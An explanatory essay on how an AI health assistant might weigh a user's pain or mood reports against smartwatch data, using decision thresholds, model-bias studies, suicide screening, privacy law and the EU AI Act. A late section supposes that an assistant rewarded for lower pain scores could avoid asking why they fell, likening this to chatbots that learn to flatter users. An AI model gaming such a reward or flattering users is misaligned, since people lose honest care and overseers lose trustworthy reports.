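If missing a real need does 20 times as much harm as asking a needless question, the assistant should ask a gentle question whenever the chance of a need is above 1 ÷ 21, or about 5%. It should therefore ask even if there is a 90% chance that nothing is wrong.

Under the same rule, an assistant needs much stronger evidence before doing something that can hurt the person. When it refuses help, the serious mistake is refusing someone who needs it. The table uses made-up numbers for how bad each mistake is, all on one scale.

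| Act | What has to be likely | Cost of acting wrongly | Cost of wrongly not acting | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a gentle question | The person needs help | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Suggest seeing a doctor | The person needs help | 4 | 20 | 17% |
| Contact a relative without permission | The person needs help | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Refuse help | The person doesn't need help | 20 | 1 | 95% |
| Report the person for fraud | The person is lying | 50 | 1 | 98% |

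Suppose that 90% of people who report a pain level of 8 are in severe pain, and that a watch shows normal data for 60% of those in severe pain and 80% of the rest. A normal reading then raises the chance that the person isn't in severe pain from 10% to about 13%, still far below the 95% needed to refuse help. The remaining 87% chance of severe pain is more than enough reason to ask about it. Flagging the person for fraud would be even harder to justify, because most people who report an 8 without being in severe pain aren't lying, and users of a private assistant have little to gain from faking pain.

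An insurer would fill in the table differently because it loses money on every false claim it pays. It might set the cost of wrongly paying a claim at 10 instead of 1, which lowers the threshold for refusal from 95% to 67%. The rule makes the choice of whose losses to count explicit, but it can't settle that choice. An assistant that works for the person shouldn't use the insurer's numbers.

The rule also assumes that acting solves the problem. If only half of the people who need help would admit it when asked, a question prevents only half of the harm from a missed need, and the threshold rises to 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. Repeated questions can also raise the threshold. At a threshold of 5%, up to 19 of every 20 questions may be needless. By the tenth needless question, the person may be so irritated that another does 5 units of harm instead of 1, which raises the threshold to 20%.

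A company's interests can bias how its assistant responds when words and data disagree. A company that worries about annoying users and losing them may have its assistant ask about the disagreement too rarely, and one that fears lawsuits may have it send people to a doctor for minor aches.

### How language models judge pain

To use the threshold, an assistant has to estimate the probability that someone needs help. The estimate will usually come from a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers have begun to test how such models assess pain.

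Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave four fairly small models six written emergency cases and asked how much pain the patient was really in. In a pilot where each case included the patient's own rating, two models returned exactly that rating every time, a third did so in 83% of its answers, and the fourth in 61%. The models may have only copied the rating rather than deferred to the patient, since the cases were typical of severe pain and gave them little reason to doubt it.

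The researchers then removed the ratings and tested 17 models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while varying only the patient's race and sex, which they stated in some versions and implied through a name in others. None of 1,386 comparisons with a white man showed a reliable difference once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. On 50 cases written by a clinician, the largest difference in rated pain was 0.17 points out of 10. The results on opioids were less precise, and the first part of the study, which tested four models, couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often patients were offered strong opioids.

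The choice of model affected the recommendations far more than the patient's identity did. Models recommended the higher opioid dose for the same white male patients in 6% to 93% of answers, depending on the model and its settings. A person in pain could therefore get very different advice from two assistants even if neither is prejudiced.

Other studies did find differences between groups. *LLM-Guided Pain Management* analyzed 3.4 million answers about patients with and without cancer. Models often recommended more or stronger opioids for patients described as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+, but also labeled them high risk. More opioids aren't necessarily better care, and a "high risk" label could count against a patient later.

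*Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) found large differences by gender in how urgently three families of models triaged identical neurological symptoms. The largest were about as big as the gap between 95% and 5%. For young women, the models favored a diagnosis of raised pressure inside the skull, which made the case seem less urgent. That diagnosis may have been a reasonable guess, since the condition is more common in young women. But a dangerous explanation isn't safe to ignore just because a less urgent one is likely, since even a 5% chance of an emergency may be well above the threshold for an urgent examination.

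Doubt in other people's writing also influences models. For *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote medical notes about four stigmatized conditions, then changed only the wording. A neutral note might state that a patient "still has 10/10 pain", while the doubting version described him as "insisting" that it was "still a 10". All nine models tended to recommend less care after reading stigmatizing notes, and a single stigmatizing sentence was enough to shift their decisions. Language that expressed doubt reduced care more than language that blamed or insulted the patient. The effect was largest for fibromyalgia, perhaps because the notes contained few objective findings to counter the doubt.

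The wording had a much bigger effect than patients' race, gender or age. When an assistant reads medical records, one skeptical phrase a doctor wrote years ago could lower its estimate of how much pain the person is in today. Letting the models reason for longer helped somewhat. Asking them to rewrite the note in neutral language first helped less, apparently because they often failed to recognize the stigmatizing phrases.

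None of these experiments gave a model a pain score and contradictory data from a watch. They suggest that models may copy a score when nothing contradicts it and discount a patient when someone else already has. An assistant's developers would have to test this conflict directly, ideally by keeping the pain score the same and changing only the watch's step count.

### "It's an 8," with normal data

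For the person with the bad back, accepting the report is the right starting point, but it shouldn't end the conversation.

It could help a lot to ask whether the pain has changed, what the person can't do today that they could do yesterday, and whether they have any new weakness in their legs, numbness around the groin or trouble controlling their bladder. These last symptoms can indicate pressure on the nerves at the base of the spine, which needs emergency treatment, and a watch probably wouldn't detect any of them. The assistant should ask about them because the person reports severe pain, whether or not the watch data looks normal. In *The Need for Continued Investment in Digital Pain Assessment* (Nirode, 2026), the pain doctor Christina Le-Short describes asking patients why they chose a particular score. Her favorite phrase is "tell me more", which invites an explanation without implying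 doubt.

Disclosing the data can help if the assistant explains why it is relevant. An assistant could say, "You walked 6,000 steps on each of the days you rated as an 8. Would it help to show your doctor how you manage that?" This treats the steps as part of the person's account, whereas "Your activity looks normal" sounds like an accusation, even if accurate.

A 13% chance that the pain isn't severe doesn't justify acting against the report, whether by quietly treating the 8 as a 5 or by suggesting the brisk walk anyway. The assistant may still have to refuse some requests, such as help with taking twice the maximum dose of a painkiller. It can refuse without doubting the person, because that dose is just as dangerous for someone whose pain really is an 8.

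### What seeing the data can do to people

Showing people their data can change how they feel, even when the data is false. In one experiment, researchers gave people with insomnia invented feedback about their sleep. By evening, the 32 who received bad feedback felt sleepier, more tired and less alert (by 0.79 standard deviations) than the 31 who received good feedback. The two groups didn't differ significantly on a test of sustained attention, so the feedback seems to have changed how people felt or described themselves more than how well they could perform.

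*Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal* (Robson, Ellis and Elder, 2022) found no such effect in healthy sleepers. The researchers gave 54 people a false sleep score and said it reflected how they usually slept. A poor score didn't make people's minds more active before bed or change how they rated the continuity of their sleep. This was a small pilot study that measured different outcomes, but people who already worry about their sleep may also be more sensitive to a bad score. The same could be true of people who worry about their pain.

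False data may affect the body. *Effects of Wearable Fitness Trackers and Activity Adequacy Mindsets* describes a randomized trial in which some participants' trackers showed fewer steps than they had taken. These participants' self-esteem and mental health declined slightly, while those of people who saw accurate counts improved. The undercounted group's average resting heart rate also rose from about 72 to 76 beats a minute. The differences in heart rate and blood pressure between the groups were barely statistically significant, so they need replication. If they are real, an assistant could worry someone with a wrong number and later mistake their faster pulse for independent evidence that something was wrong.

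Most users don't seem to feel harmed. In a Canadian survey described in *Sleep, Health Care–Seeking Behaviors, and Perceptions*, 44% of wearable users thought the devices had improved their sleep, 48% saw no effect and 4.5% thought their sleep had gotten worse. People who had a bad experience may have stopped wearing the device, though. An exerciser interviewed for *The More You Give the Wearable, the More It Gives You* recalled becoming a little obsessed with his morning recovery score and immediately feeling bad if it was low.

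An assistant should ask how someone feels before showing them a score. Otherwise their answer may partly repeat the score, and the assistant could mistake it for independent evidence. It should also say what the device measured. If it says "Your watch recorded little movement between midnight and seven," the person can still reply that they lay awake the whole time.

### "I'm fine," with signs of a crisis

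Suppose someone tells the assistant "I'm fine", but their watch has recorded three hours of sleep a night for a week. They have stopped leaving the house, and they recently asked how to find a new home for their dog. They might have a new baby or be moving to a building that doesn't allow pets, but they could also be planning suicide.

When a person's data suggests a risk of suicide but their answer doesn't, the assistant should ask about suicide directly and say why: "You've slept very little this week, and you asked about finding a home for your dog. Are you having thoughts of suicide?" Accepting their answer would respect their words, but missing a crisis could do enormous harm. If missing a crisis is 1,000 times as bad as asking a needless question, the assistant should ask whenever the chance of a crisis is above about 0.1%. Asking directly doesn't appear to put the idea of suicide into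 people's heads. Disclosing the data is better than hiding it here, because it gives the person something specific to explain.

If the person says no, the assistant can accept the explanation and still mention where to find help. Mentioning help goes mildly against their report but leaves every decision to them. Contacting a relative or the police is far more intrusive. It can endanger the person, reveal private information to someone who mistreats them, or make them unwilling to confide in an assistant again.

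Even a good detector would make many mistakes. Suppose it screens 100,000 users, 150 of whom are in a suicidal crisis. (This share is based on OpenAI's estimate of 0.15%, which is for conversations with explicit signs and isn't a count of people in danger.) If the detector catches 90% of the people in crisis and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it flags 135 people who are in crisis and about 999 who aren't. About 12% of the people it flags are therefore in crisis.

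This is far above the threshold for asking a question. If an unnecessary police visit does 200 units of harm on the same scale, the threshold for sending the police would be 200 ÷ 1,200, or about 17%, so a flag alone doesn't justify sending them. The real threshold should be higher, because the assistant can ask first. If a question would lead half of the people in crisis to accept help, a police visit can benefit only the other half, and the threshold rises to 200 ÷ 700, or about 29%.

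The person's next reply can change the probability much more than another night of sleep data can. If they say they have already taken an overdose, the assistant should urge them to call emergency services immediately, and the case for contacting outside help itself, if it can, becomes much stronger. A person could also decide in advance whom the assistant may contact and under what circumstances. That reduces the conflict between autonomy and safety, because the assistant would be following the person's own instructions when it contacted a friend.

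In both cases, the assistant leans toward the possibility that the person needs help, which is why it accepts "It's an 8" but questions "I'm fine." The signals can justify offering more help than the person asked for, but almost never less.

### A report that has drifted

A mismatch can also appear gradually. Suppose that for most of a year, the person with the bad back reported an average pain of 6, with a day-to-day standard deviation of 1 point. On a typical day, they took two painkillers and walked about 5,000 steps. For the past week they have reported an average of 8, but their step count and painkiller use haven't changed.

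A rise of 2 points is unlikely to be chance, because it is more than five times the typical error of a seven-day average (about 0.38 points if daily scores vary independently). But it isn't clear from the numbers what has changed. The pain may be worse, and the person may be forcing themselves to keep walking. They may use the scale differently after a friend described a pain of 6 that sounded much milder than theirs. They may have concluded that nobody responds to a 6. Or a new watch may count more steps, hiding a real drop in activity.

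Comparing people with their own past avoids many differences between individuals, which is also why personal brain models worked better than one model for everyone. But the relationship between a person's reports and the signal may still change. If the assistant changes a reported 8 to a 6 because 5,000 steps used to go with a 6, it assumes that this relationship has stayed the same, which it needs to check.

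The assistant should also not accept each new score without comment, because a lasting increase may be a sign of a new problem. The best response is to ask the person to compare today with their own earlier description: "In March, you described a 6 as being able to cook but not sit through a film. How does today compare?" If they can no longer cook, the pain has probably gotten worse. If they can cook and sit through a film, they may be using the number differently. The assistant should keep the 8 in the record and add the explanation, so that a doctor can see both.

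Once the person has answered, a chart of their pain scores and step counts might help them notice a pattern, such as worse pain the day after a long walk. The assistant can reasonably suggest a doctor's appointment even if the cause is unclear, since the chance of a real change is probably well above 17%.

An assistant should pay at least as much attention when reports improve while the data worsen. If someone's pain ratings fall from 6 to 3 while they walk half as far and sleep badly, they may have less pain because they avoid everything that hurts, or they may have stopped telling the assistant the truth because it never seemed to help. An assistant rewarded for lower pain scores would have an incentive not to ask why, just as a chatbot trained on people's ratings can learn to flatter them. Its developers should check whether it asks about surprising improvements as often as it asks about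 surprising deterioration.

### Data gathered for care

The case for asking more questions depends on who sees the answers. Suppose the assistant notes "possible mismatch between pain and activity" whenever there is at least a 5% chance that a question would help. Up to 95% of those notes could be about people who need no help. That error rate is acceptable if the note only reminds the assistant to ask, but in an insurer's file the same note would look like evidence that the person was exaggerating.

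The wording of a summary matters for the same reason. If the assistant writes that someone "insists their pain is an 8 despite normal activity", it introduces the kind of doubt that led models to recommend less care in Huang and colleagues' experiment. "Reports pain of 8; step count typical for them" gives the same facts without implying doubt.

Someone who connects their watch to get help with sleep hasn't agreed to let an insurer use the data to judge a disability claim. Under the EU data protection principle of *purpose limitation*, organizations must collect personal data for specific purposes and can't freely reuse it for incompatible ones. Asking for consent again doesn't fully solve the problem, because a person who will lose their benefits if they refuse can hardly choose freely.

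OpenAI promises not to use connected health data, or conversations that draw on it, to train its foundation models or target ads. If a user disconnects a source, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but anything already mentioned in a conversation stays until the user deletes that conversation. An assistant that discloses data in a chat therefore creates a second copy of it. The consumer product doesn't come with the agreement that the US health privacy law HIPAA requires when a company handles patient data for a hospital or insurer. The promise about training and ads also doesn't stop an insurer from asking a user for their chats.

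Default settings affect consent too. When Health launched in July 2026, ChatGPT asked for permission before using connected data, unless the user chose to always allow it. Since September, new connections have followed the user's general setting for plugins, which defaults to "Allow low-risk actions". The menu lists this option after "Allow read actions", so it seems to let ChatGPT read health data without asking each time. Fewer prompts make the assistant more convenient and more likely to notice a crisis, but they also make it easier for someone to forget, during a conversation about work, that it can see their sleep data.

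Since February 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Outside those exceptions, an employer can't use AI to judge from camera footage whether employees are as happy as they say they are.

The ban has gaps that matter for pain. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a heartbeat, so the definition doesn't cover software that looks for distress only in the content of typed messages. Under the Act's introductory text, emotions also don't include physical states such as pain or fatigue. A system that claimed to detect whether a warehouse worker's back really hurt might therefore escape the ban, although data protection and employment law would still apply. But many of the same facial movements can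 express pain, disgust or distress, so a system sold as a pain detector may in practice infer emotions.

The ban covers only workplaces and schools, so it usually doesn't apply to an insurer that analyzes a claimant's face. The Act classes most other emotion recognition as high-risk, so providers have to meet requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight. Those rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.
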